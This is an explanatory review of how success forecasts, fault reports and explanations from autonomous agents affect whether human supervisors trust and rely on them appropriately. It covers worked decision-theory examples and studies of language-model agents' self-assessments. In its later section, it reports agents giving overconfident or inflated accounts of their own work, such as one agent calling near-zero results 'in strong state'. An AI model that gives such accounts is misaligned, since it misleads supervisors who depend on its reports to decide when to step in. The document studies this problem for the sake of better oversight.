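# Do an autonomous agent's success forecasts, fault reports and explanations help people trust it the right amount?

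## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a machine to what the machine can do. The question arises when someone supervising a robot, an automated vehicle or a software agent has to decide when to let it act and when to check its work or take over. It first arose with industrial automation, and the same ideas now apply to AI systems that give advice or carry out whole tasks. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022), a survey of the field, traces the idea to Muir, who wrote in 1987 that supervisors must match their trust to the machine's trustworthiness and use the machine accordingly.

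*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) describes one such supervisor, who operates an unmanned ground vehicle at a remote site from a command centre elsewhere. The vehicle's sensors detect nearby obstacles and hazards, but limited bandwidth keeps much of that information from reaching the operator. The operator can let the vehicle drive itself, or switch to manual control for the whole route or a difficult stretch of it. In the paper's simulation, driving into a crater ends the task, and patches of debris push the vehicle off course when it drives itself. The operator may lose the vehicle in a crater by trusting it too much, or spend time and effort steering it when it would have arrived on its own by trusting it too little.

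Three kinds of report might help this operator. A success forecast is the agent's estimate of how likely it is to succeed at the task, given as a probability or a verbal grade. The robot in the simulation produces one by running each drive 100 times in advance, comparing the spread of results with a minimum acceptable score, and displaying one of five grades from "very bad" to "very good". A fault report is a notice that an input, a state of the world or the agent's own performance is not what the agent expected, such as dust on the lens or terrain unlike anything in the training data. An explanation is an account of why the agent chose an action or how it reached a result, such as that the robot turned left because its map shows a crater ahead.

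All of these reports concern the present case, which a general accuracy figure does not. Cancro and colleagues observe that a supervisor who knows a system was right in 99% of its tests still can't tell whether it is wrong this time. One report can also affect how much weight to give another. For example, a high success forecast is of little use if the agent has also detected that its input lies far outside its training data. Inconsistent terms can cause confusion too. Cancro and colleagues found one group of researchers using "confidence" for a system's past success rate and another using it for how closely the present case resembles the training data.

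### Trust and reliance

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the agent act, or accepting its result, without taking over. They link trust to reliance through a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a robot's automatic mode and intend to use it, but keep driving by hand because there is no time to switch or because switching takes more effort than it saves. A heavy workload, or high confidence in one's own driving, can also change reliance without changing trust.

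People also rely on systems they do not trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that a person may have a low opinion of a system and still have to use it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews with students who doubted AI's competence, citing hallucinations and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. So evidence that a report changed people's opinion of an agent does not show that it changed their behavior, or vice versa.

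### What makes trust appropriate

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and ability in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. An operator with poor resolution trusts a robot about as much among debris as on open ground, although its chances of success differ widely. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or time. With high functional specificity, an operator might trust the robot's obstacle avoidance but not its weaker route planning. With high temporal specificity, trust changes with the robot's ability from moment to moment rather than staying at a long-run average.

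A person's trust can be calibrated on average without resolution. Suppose the robot completes 70% of its routes and the operator puts its chances at 70% on every route. The estimate is exactly right on average but doesn't help the operator choose which routes to drive by hand. For a supervisor, calibrated trust means trust that matches the agent's real ability on the task at hand, which also requires resolution. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) records a further condition from the older literature, that trust counts as calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so a match by luck would not qualify.

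People whose trust in an automated system doesn't match its capabilities tend to rely on it too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect or under-use of it "disuse". They attributed much disuse to false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is.

Two more terms describe how people misuse a system. Automation complacency is insufficient monitoring of a system that usually works, and automation bias is a readiness to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence. Bias leads to errors of commission, in which the person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of both and concluded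 that attention is central to each. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. If they are right, a report could correct an operator's opinion of the robot and still fail to prevent a crash, because the operator was busy with another task.

### Measuring the supervisor

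Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, often with the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale. McGrath and colleagues tested this scale on current AI applications and shortened it to three items. Scores on both versions rose and fell with how trustworthy experimenters made the system, and scores on the short version predicted people's intention to rely on it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), which reviews these scales, warns that a high or low score cannot by itself establish good judgement. Scores are also a weak proxy for behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), questionnaire answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far people followed an AI's advice, and the paper also reports negative correlations within its separate experimental conditions.

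Reliance shows in what people do. Conlon and colleagues count the actions that the robot took and the actions that the operator took, and divide the difference by the total:

control proportion = (robot actions − operator actions) / (robot actions + operator actions)

The result is +1 if the robot drove throughout and −1 if the operator did. When an AI only gives advice, researchers often count how many final decisions agree with the advice, or how often people switch to it after first answering differently. These counts measure how much people rely on the AI, but heavy reliance may be right or wrong.

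To find out which, a researcher needs to know when the agent succeeds and when it fails. The over-reliance rate is the share of the agent's failures that the supervisor accepted. The under-reliance rate is the share of its successes that the supervisor rejected or took over. Under-reliance is harder to observe outside a laboratory, because once the supervisor takes over the driving, nobody sees whether the robot would have succeeded. In a simulation, the experimenter can rerun the drive without the supervisor.

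Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise, has its own names for the same quantities. If a success is the signal and "accept" is the positive answer, the hit rate is the share of successes the person accepts, which equals one minus the under-reliance rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of failures the person accepts, which is the over-reliance rate. If the person's job is to spot failures instead, a hit is a takeover on a task the agent would have failed, and a false alarm is a takeover on a task it would have completed successfully.

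### Measuring the agent's forecasts

An agent's forecasts can be well calibrated when its supervisor's trust is not, and vice versa. Forecast calibration is how closely the agent's stated probabilities match its actual success rates. To compute calibration error, a researcher groups similar forecasts, finds the gap between each group's average forecast and its actual success rate, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If an agent forecasts a 90% chance of success on each of 40 tasks and completes 32 of them, its success rate is 80% and that group's gap is 10 percentage points.

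Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate tasks that succeed from tasks that fail. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random forecasts score 0.5 on average, and perfect separation scores 1.

An agent can do well on calibration error and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. For example, an agent might succeed on 70 of 100 tasks and forecast a 70% chance of success on each. Its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its forecasts are useless for choosing between tasks. If it instead forecasts 55% for every task it goes on to complete and 50% for every task it goes on to fail, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but a supervisor who took the forecasts at face value would think it had about an even chance on every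 task. Calibration error also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. In the second case, it is 46.5 percentage points if the 55% and 50% forecasts are grouped separately and 16.5 points if they are grouped together.

### One hundred tasks, two supervisors

The same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose again that an agent succeeds on 70 of 100 tasks, and that two supervisors each accept its work on 70 tasks and take over the other 30. Supervisor A picks the 70 at random, while Supervisor B has some insight into which tasks will go well.

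| | Successes accepted (of 70) | Failures accepted (of 30) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Right calls (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 49 | 21 | 21/30 = 70% | 21/70 = 30% | 58 |
| Supervisor B | 65 | 5 | 5/30 = 17% | 5/70 = 7% | 90 |

A and B both accept at a rate equal to the agent's reliability. Both might well say that they trust the agent to succeed about 70% of the time, and both would be correct. But A accepts more than four times as many failures as B and rejects more than four times as many successes. The AUROC of their yes-or-no decisions would be 0.88 for B and 0.5 for A, the same as for the agent that always states 70%.

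*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a similar case, in which an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. The accuracy of their joint decisions can be anywhere from 33.3%, if people override the AI only when it is right, to 100%, if they override it only when it is wrong. In the 100-task example, the range is 40 to 100 correct decisions. No other rate of acceptance leaves a wider range, so an average match is among the least informative results a study could report.

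Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formalize this distinction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own, and compare it with the level a perfectly rational decision-maker would choose on the same information. Over-reliance means exceeding that level. Any remaining shortfall is discrimination loss, which arises when a person follows the AI the right number of times but on the wrong occasions. If each right call in the example scores one point, and the available information would let a perfect supervisor spot every failure, that supervisor would accept 70 tasks and score 100. A and B also accept 70, so neither over-relies in this sense, and A's missing 42 points and B's missing 10 are entirely discrimination loss. A would have scored 70 instead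 of 58 by accepting every task without looking at it.

They make two objections to the usual definition, which counts every accepted failure as over-reliance. First, it can give contradictory results. A team that does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone appears to under-rely on the AI, yet if most of its errors are accepted mistakes, it is over-relying by the usual definition. Second, the definition ignores the odds. Accepting a task with a 95% chance of success is sensible even when the task fails, but the usual rate counts that failure the same as a reckless acceptance. This second objection is sound, and it means that even an excellent supervisor will rarely reach zero. The simpler rates remain useful for comparing people who face the same tasks, because the same bad luck affects everyone's count.

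They are much less useful for comparing studies, because researchers divide by different totals. Supervisor A's 21 accepted failures are 70% of the agent's failures, 30% of A's acceptances and 21% of all tasks. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports an over-reliance rate of 1.7%, but this is a share of the cases in which people were initially right, so it isn't comparable with any of A's percentages. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Ten checked only whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. Another ten used a newer approach that also considers what people answered before they saw the advice. It counts how often people who were wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right rejected incorrect advice. It leaves out people who would have made the AI's mistake unaided, whereas the older approach counts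 them as over-relying. But it requires a first answer from the person, which an operator watching a robot drive has usually not given.

Whichever denominator is used, a change in the level of trust must be distinguished from a change in its accuracy. Suppose supervisor A sees a reassuring display that carries no information about individual tasks, and now accepts 90 tasks at random instead of 70. On average, A accepts 63 successes and 27 failures. Under-reliance falls from 30% to 10%, and over-reliance rises from 70% to 90%. A even makes more correct decisions, 66 instead of 58, because this agent succeeds more often than it fails. Whether that is a gain depends on how much harm a failure does. A trust questionnaire would probably show an improvement, as would a count of acceptances, but A is no better at telling successes from failures. A fall in one error rate without a matching rise in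 the other would show that a report had improved the supervisor's judgement. Neither a rise in trust nor an acceptance rate that matches the agent's average success rate shows calibration.

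## When a report should help, in theory

How much people trust an agent can differ from how much they rely on it. For this reason, Israelsen and Ahmed (2017) argue in *Dave…I can assure you …that it’s going to be all right …*, a survey of agent features meant to influence trust, that designers should try to correct what users do with an agent rather than how much they say they trust it. Decision theory provides a way to judge what users do, by assigning a value to each outcome and finding the choice with the best average result.

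### The reliance threshold

Suppose a task is worth 10 points if the agent succeeds and −30 if it fails and nobody catches the failure, while doing the task by hand is worth 2. If the agent succeeds with probability p, relying on it is worth on average

10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30

This is more than 2 when p is greater than 0.8, so the supervisor should rely on the agent when its chance of success exceeds 80% and otherwise do the task by hand. In general, if success is worth S, failure F and manual work M, the threshold is (M − F) / (S − F). It would be 47% if a failure lost only 5 points, and 95% if a failure lost 150.

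Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) derive the same kind of rule from the person's own accuracy and effort in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* The 2 points for manual work could describe an operator who always succeeds but puts in 8 points' worth of effort, or one who succeeds 90% of the time and puts in 4. Bansal and colleagues also point out that an agent's accuracy matters only on the tasks people leave to it, so a less accurate agent can be the better teammate if its extra errors fall on tasks the person would have done anyway.

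### Accurate, biased and uninformative forecasts

Now suppose that the agent has a 95% chance of success on half the tasks and a 55% chance on the other half, and that the supervisor can't tell them apart. Every task then seems to have a 75% chance, which is below the threshold, so the best policy is to do everything by hand. Success forecasts could change this in several ways:

| Forecasts for the two halves | Calibration error | AUROC | Supervisor's best guess at what to do | Average points |
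|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Do everything by hand | 2 |
| 95% and 55% | 0 | 0.77 | Rely on the first half only | 5 |
| 99% and 85%, taken at face value | 17 points | 0.77 | Rely on everything | 0 |
| 99% and 85%, bias known | 17 points | 0.77 | Rely on the first half only | 5 |
| 75% for every task | 0 | 0.5 | Do everything by hand | 2 |

With accurate forecasts, the supervisor earns an average of 8 points on the first half and 2 on the second. The overconfident forecasts are both above 80%, so a supervisor who believes them relies on the agent every time and does worse than with no forecast. Such overconfidence is common in AI agents. But the two forecasts still separate the easy tasks from the hard ones, so a supervisor who has learned that the agent succeeds on 55% of the tasks it forecasts at 85% does as well as one with accurate forecasts. The constant forecast of 75% is perfectly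 calibrated but useless, because it doesn't separate the easy tasks from the hard ones.

Neither AUROC nor calibration error, the usual measures of forecast quality, predicts these results. Forecasts with the same AUROC lead to averages of 0 and 5, and forecasts with no calibration error lead to 2 and 5. A forecast helps if it separates tasks on which the supervisor should make different choices, and if the supervisor reads it correctly. Even an accurate forecast doesn't help when the stakes make the choice obvious. If a failure lost only 5 points, the supervisor should rely on the agent for both halves, whatever the agent forecasts.

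Learning to read a biased forecast takes experience, and the supervisor gets worse results while gaining it. Each time the supervisor relies on the agent for a task marked "85%", the result is on average 10 points worse than manual work. After 20 such tasks the supervisor would expect 17 successes and see about 11. Underconfidence is harder to discover. If the agent forecast 75% and 35% instead of 95% and 55%, a supervisor who believed it would do everything by hand and never find out how often the agent would have succeeded.

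### What the supervisor already knows

A report must also give the supervisor new information. If the operator of a remote vehicle can already see from the camera which routes are easy, the operator earns 5 points with or without an accurate forecast.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) divides the effect of AI advice into the value of its new information and the loss from people's misuse of it. Advice does harm when the loss is greater than the value. In the example above, the overconfident forecasts contain information worth 3 points, the difference between 2 and 5. The supervisor loses 5 points by taking them at face value, and so ends up 2 points worse off.

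They are most interested in correlation neglect, the mistake of treating advice as independent evidence when it rests partly on facts already considered. Suppose an operator thinks a drive has a two-in-three chance of success, or odds of 2 to 1. A map showing clear ground multiplies the odds by 1.5, to 3 to 1, or 75%. At 75%, the operator should drive by hand, which is worth 2 points, because letting the robot drive is worth 0. The robot then correctly forecasts 75%, using the same map. If the operator counts the map a second time, the odds rise to 4.5 to 1, or 82%, and the correct forecast leads the operator to let the robot drive.

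In the model, people who make this mistake still benefit from AI advice when it overlaps little with their own information. With moderate overlap, the advice makes their decisions worse if the AI is weak and better if it is stronger. With high overlap, the best decisions come from either the person or the AI deciding alone.

People can also fail to use information that is new to them. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measured how much of the decision-relevant information in one task was reflected in people's decisions. The AI's predictions provided about 65% of the possible value of this information. People's decisions provided about 15% when they worked unaided and only 30% when they saw the AI's predictions.

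### Human-aligned calibration

A calibrated forecast can be hard to use well even when it contains new information. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved this in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* for people who combine an AI's forecast with their own judgement. They assume that a rational person who relies on the AI at some level of confidence would also rely on it if the forecast, or the person's own confidence, were higher. They call such a policy monotone, and they show that the best policy is sometimes not monotone.

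For example, suppose that a robot forecasts either 65% or 85%, that its operator feels either doubtful or confident about the drive, and that all four combinations are equally common. The actual success rates are:

| | Robot forecasts 65% | Robot forecasts 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Operator doubtful | 35% | 95% |
| Operator confident | 95% | 75% |

The robot's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since each column averages to the stated figure. The operator's confidence is also a good guide, because drives the operator feels confident about succeed more often than those the operator doubts. But drives go worse when the forecast is high and the operator is confident than when only one of these is true, perhaps because smooth, open ground sometimes hides soft sand. With the payoffs used above, the best policy is to rely on the robot when exactly one of the two signals is favorable, which averages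 5 points, but few operators would think of that. The best monotone policy, relying on the robot when at least one signal is favorable, averages 4.5, and following the forecast alone averages 3.

Human alignment is the condition that rules such cases out. If h is the person's confidence and b the AI's forecast, it requires that

P(success | h, b) ≤ P(success | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

The real chance of success must never fall when the person or the agent becomes more optimistic and the other does not become less so. If this condition holds, some monotone policy is the best available. If it fails slightly, the loss is at most proportional to the size of the failure. Human-aligned calibration means meeting both this condition and ordinary calibration.

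One way to achieve it is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the forecasts separately at each level of the person's confidence. The robot in the example would ask how confident the operator was and, depending on the answer, replace its 65% with 35% or 95%, and its 85% with 95% or 75%. The operator could then apply the 80% threshold to the new forecast and earn the full 5 points. But the operator would first have to form and state a judgement, which takes time and attention.

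Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with 703 people and a card game. In each round, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess. Three groups had the same AI, calibrated by design, but the experimenters varied its alignment with participants by biasing which cards participants saw. The largest violation of alignment was about 20 percentage points in the worst-aligned group, the same as in the table above, and 6 and 10 points in the other two. When their first guess was the worse bet, participants in the two better-aligned groups switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group.

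This comparison is weaker support for the theory than it looks. The groups saw different cards, so they differed in the quality of their own evidence as well as in alignment. The best monotone policy would also have scored almost the same in every group, so the theory's limit explains little of the gap. A fourth group provides a cleaner test because it saw cards chosen in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but with forecasts that the experimenters had multicalibrated using data from other participants. The largest violation fell to 12 points, but participants ended on the better bet only about 2 percentage points more often.

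Alignment may matter more for how quickly people learn. Suppose there are 13 possible forecasts and four levels of personal confidence. Without alignment, a supervisor has to learn the right choice for each of the 52 combinations, but with perfect alignment they need only four cut-offs, one for each level of confidence. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) derived bounds on the total loss during learning. With H levels of confidence, B possible forecasts and T tasks, the loss in the hardest cases grows at least in proportion to √(H·B·T). Under perfect alignment, a simple algorithm keeps it to the order of √(H·T·log T), however many forecasts are possible. The proof assumes that the learner finds out after each task how both choices would have turned out, whereas an operator who takes over from a robot doesn't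 find out how the robot would have done.

### Explanations: checking or learning

An explanation often just rearranges information the person already has. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that a perfectly rational person who can see an AI's inputs and its prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. Real people can gain, because working through the inputs takes effort and they make mistakes. An explanation can also show the remote operator inputs that limited bandwidth had kept out of view, such as a crater on the robot's map.

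*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer. Its main example is an AI that judges whether a maze has a way out. If the AI only answers "yes", a person must solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If it also highlights a route, the person can check the route in a few seconds. In contrast, highlighting the words that led an AI to call a film review positive doesn't settle whether the review is positive. The words may be a plausible reason for a wrong answer. If they are clearly a bad reason, the answer may still be right, and the person has to read the whole review to find out.

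An explanation can help by making the agent's work easier to check. Suppose the payoffs above apply and that checking without an explanation means redoing the whole task, so it saves nothing. If a reliable check with an explanation takes only 1 point off the payoff, the supervisor can check every task and do only the failures by hand. With the agent succeeding 75% of the time, this averages 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − 1 = 7 points, compared with 5 from accurate forecasts. If each check takes off 3 points, the average falls to 5. The supervisor would then do best by using both forecasts and explanations, relying on the agent for the 95% tasks and checking the 55% ones, for an average of 5.7.

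Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from published experiments. They judged that the explanations in 24 of them did not let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of these, people working with the AI did not outperform the better of the person and the AI alone. In the other three they did, both with and without explanations. In all five cases where the explanations did allow verification, the team outperformed both. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published, and the tasks with checkable answers differed from the rest in other ways.

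The rival argument is that explanations teach people how an agent works, which helps them with later cases. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research, concludes that the main function of explanation is to help people learn. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) lists hypotheses from psychology, including that explanations help people predict what will happen and that they change beliefs only if people can build a new mental model from them. For example, an operator might learn from a robot's explanations that it mistakes shadows for craters. The operator could then expect needless detours whenever the robot later drove in low sun, whether or not it explained them. In the worked example, an operator who learned in this way to recognise the 55% tasks would earn 5 points instead of 2 from then on, without verifying anything.

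Fok and Weld accept part of this. They say that faithful explanations, which name what really caused the agent's choice, may help people understand its abilities better over time. Their claim that faithfulness matters less than verifiability covers only isolated decisions. The disagreement is therefore about whether an agent's errors follow a pattern that people can learn from its explanations. People cannot learn one if the errors are random or the explanations are unfaithful, and learning one doesn't help if the developer replaces the agent before they can use what they learned. A good test would measure people's decisions on new cases after the explanations had stopped.

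Guo, Ustun and Hullman go further and reject verifiability as a requirement. They argue that information which verifies nothing, such as a general warning that an agent is unreliable, can help by leading people to rely on their own knowledge instead. Their reanalysis of an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews found that highlighting the words an AI relied on raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. People can't learn anything about the AI or the review from random highlights, so much of the 10-point gain probably had another cause, which makes the experiment a weaker counterexample than it seems.

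### Fault reports and rare faults

The value of a fault report depends heavily on how common faults are. Suppose that a fault affects 1% of tasks, and that a detector raises an alarm for 95% of the tasks with a fault and 5% of those without. Out of 10,000 tasks, 100 have a fault, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 495 false alarms among the other 9,900. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

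P(fault | alarm) = 95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

About five alarms in six are false, although the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds of task. The share of genuine alarms would be 68% if faults affected one task in ten, but less than 2% if they affected one in a thousand.

Whether the supervisor should take over after an alarm again depends on the threshold. Suppose the agent fails whenever there is a fault and succeeds otherwise. After an alarm, its chance of success is still 84%, which is above the 80% threshold, so the supervisor should let it carry on. Ignoring every alarm averages 9.6 points per task, compared with 9.5 for taking over at every alarm. If a failure cost 100 points instead of 30, the threshold would be 93%, and the supervisor should take over.

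A detector with fewer false alarms would also change the answer. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, about half of all alarms are genuine, and taking over at each one raises the average to 9.8. A second detector can also help. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, the chance of a fault when both raise an alarm is 78%. Amin and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine, where a doctor and an AI each have too little evidence to diagnose a rare disease but have enough when they combine it. Two detectors that depend on the same dusty camera would not have this advantage, and an operator who treated them as independent would count the same evidence twice.

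Even the original detector is useful if the supervisor can respond to an alarm without taking over. Suppose checking the camera deducts 1 point and always reveals whether there is a fault. Checking after every alarm, and taking over only when there is a fault, averages 9.8 points, even though most checks find nothing wrong. Checking on every task would average only 8.9. These figures don't account for the effect of repeated false alarms on people, who may stop checking.

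## Are the agents' reports true?

In the worked example, a supervisor who believed overconfident forecasts did worse than one who had no forecast. Researchers can measure how often reports are false without studying supervisors. They ask an agent for a report, then compare it with the outcome of the task, the log of the agent's actions or the state of a simulator. Most of the agents in these tests run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots and coding assistants. These agents state a probability when asked, whereas the robot described earlier computes its forecast by simulating the drive.

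### Forecasts before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The average task needed edits to 107 lines in four files. A second copy of each model, which could read files but not run the code, estimated the first copy's chance of success. It did this before the work began, using the task description and the existing code, and again when the work was 25%, 50% and 75% done. After the work, it reviewed the finished change, with instructions either to judge whether the change was correct or to look for bugs and then give an estimate.

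| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean forecast 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Mean forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC 75% of the way through | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
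| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The forecasts were mostly wrong by being too optimistic. Across all the methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks put it below 30%. The forecasts were also poor at separating successes from failures, with AUROCs not far above the 0.5 expected from random numbers.

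All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than in an ordinary review afterwards, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change draws attention away from how hard the task is. On one task, which involved a web browser's dark mode, the model first forecast a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting it couldn't look up. After reviewing a tidy piece of code, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the change failed.

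Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts fell between the first and last checks by an average of 46 points for tasks that succeeded and 38 points for tasks that failed. A supervisor who took over whenever the forecast dropped sharply would have interrupted successful tasks slightly more often than failing ones. Consulting other models before the work began would not have helped either. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct, because the models predicted success for almost every task.

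Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had earlier asked ten models for a forecast of success after every action on 499 programming tasks. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four models were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the first step.

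The rising forecasts in this experiment seem to conflict with the falling ones that Kaddour and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also asked for forecasts differently. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy and told it to consider whether the agent showed signs of confusion. If that explains the conflict, the forecast depends partly on who is asked and how, which is another reason not to trust the number without checking it.

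Agents' informal remarks can be just as optimistic. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) asked agents to improve on the methods in published machine-learning papers. An agent using GPT-5 beat the best method it had been given in only 1 of 15 runs. On one task it wrote that "returns should improve substantially" when its scores were near zero. It later described its work as "in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method. It made such remarks after changing the code or starting a new job, before testing whether the change had worked.

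Overconfidence also affects what agents choose to attempt. In another of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, a model was offered nine coding jobs in a row. It earned $1 for each accepted job it did successfully and lost $1 for each one it failed, and the experimenters chose the jobs so that it could do half of them. The model could see the results of its earlier jobs. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Every model kept forecasting success more than half the time. The models' choices were reasonable given their forecasts, so the forecasts were the main problem. If an agent like this had to decide when to ask its supervisor for help, it would ask too rarely.

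### What rescaling can repair

When forecasts are consistently too high, a developer can lower them. A common method, Platt scaling, uses past results to fit an S-shaped curve that converts each raw forecast into a new probability. Kaddour and colleagues applied it to the forecasts GPT-5.2-Codex made after attempting each task, and calibration error fell from 42 percentage points to 1.

But the curve always rises, so rescaling leaves the forecasts in the same order and the AUROC stays at 0.58. Most of the rescaled forecasts must therefore lie fairly close to the average success rate of 35%. Forecasts that low would still protect a supervisor with the payoffs used earlier, who does better relying on the agent only when its chance of success is above 80%. Accepting work with a 35% chance of success loses 16 points on average, while doing it by hand earns 2. However, rescaling can't show the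 supervisor which third of the changes are good.

Looking for bugs can make a model's forecasts more informative, but it didn't for every model. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts by about as much for successes (11 points) as for failures (12 points), which is no better than rescaling them. Gemini's forecasts fell by 5 points for successes and 18 for failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16, but the gap between successes and failures was not statistically significant for either model alone. In one case, an agent had added a line of code so that a library catalogue would return an extra identifier. After an ordinary review, the forecast chance of success was 85%. The search for bugs found that a later step would remove the identifier, and the forecast was 25%. Reviews that looked for bugs cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary reviews.

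Another approach is to train agents on the results of their own work. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence with every action in text-based household, adventure and shopping tasks. If the stated confidence is c, and y is 1 when the whole task succeeds and 0 when it fails, the model earns a reward of 1 − (c − y)². When the true chance of success is p, the average reward is

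1 − (c − p)² − p(1 − p)

This is highest when c equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. On recorded runs, training raised AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

Much of that gain reflected how far each run had gone. A formula that used only the step number and the model's output length scored 0.79 to 0.86. After removing the influence of both, Hathidara found AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.81 for the trained model and 0.48 to 0.53 for the untrained one. In live runs, the trained model mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such forecasts would help a supervisor more in deciding which tasks to hand over than in deciding when to step in.

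### Newer models

Some of these results are now out of date. In 2025, Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models generally forecast no better than older ones on 1,140 short programming tasks, although Claude models were improving. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues asked 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 to rate their confidence after finishing a task. Calibration had improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination had improved on customer-service tasks but not on general research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

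Their study also shows that a faulty test can make an agent look overconfident, because its confident, correct answers count as failures when the answer key is wrong. Of the 50 customer-service tasks in the original benchmark, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. Calibration improved when the researchers left those tasks out.

Not every new model overrates itself. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to rebuild computer programs from scratch and then estimate their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average, and their estimates had little to do with their actual scores on each program. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, but Claude Opus 5 mostly underrated itself. Opus 5 scored about 97%, which left it almost no room to overrate itself. A supervisor who had learned to discount Opus 4.8's estimates would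 be wrong to discount Opus 5's by the same amount.

The same study shows that averages can make a model look better at forecasting than it is. Both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predicted roughly an hour and a half for most programs. Opus 4.8 looks much more accurate because its runs happened to average about that long. On average, it predicted 99 minutes per program and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and took 17.5.

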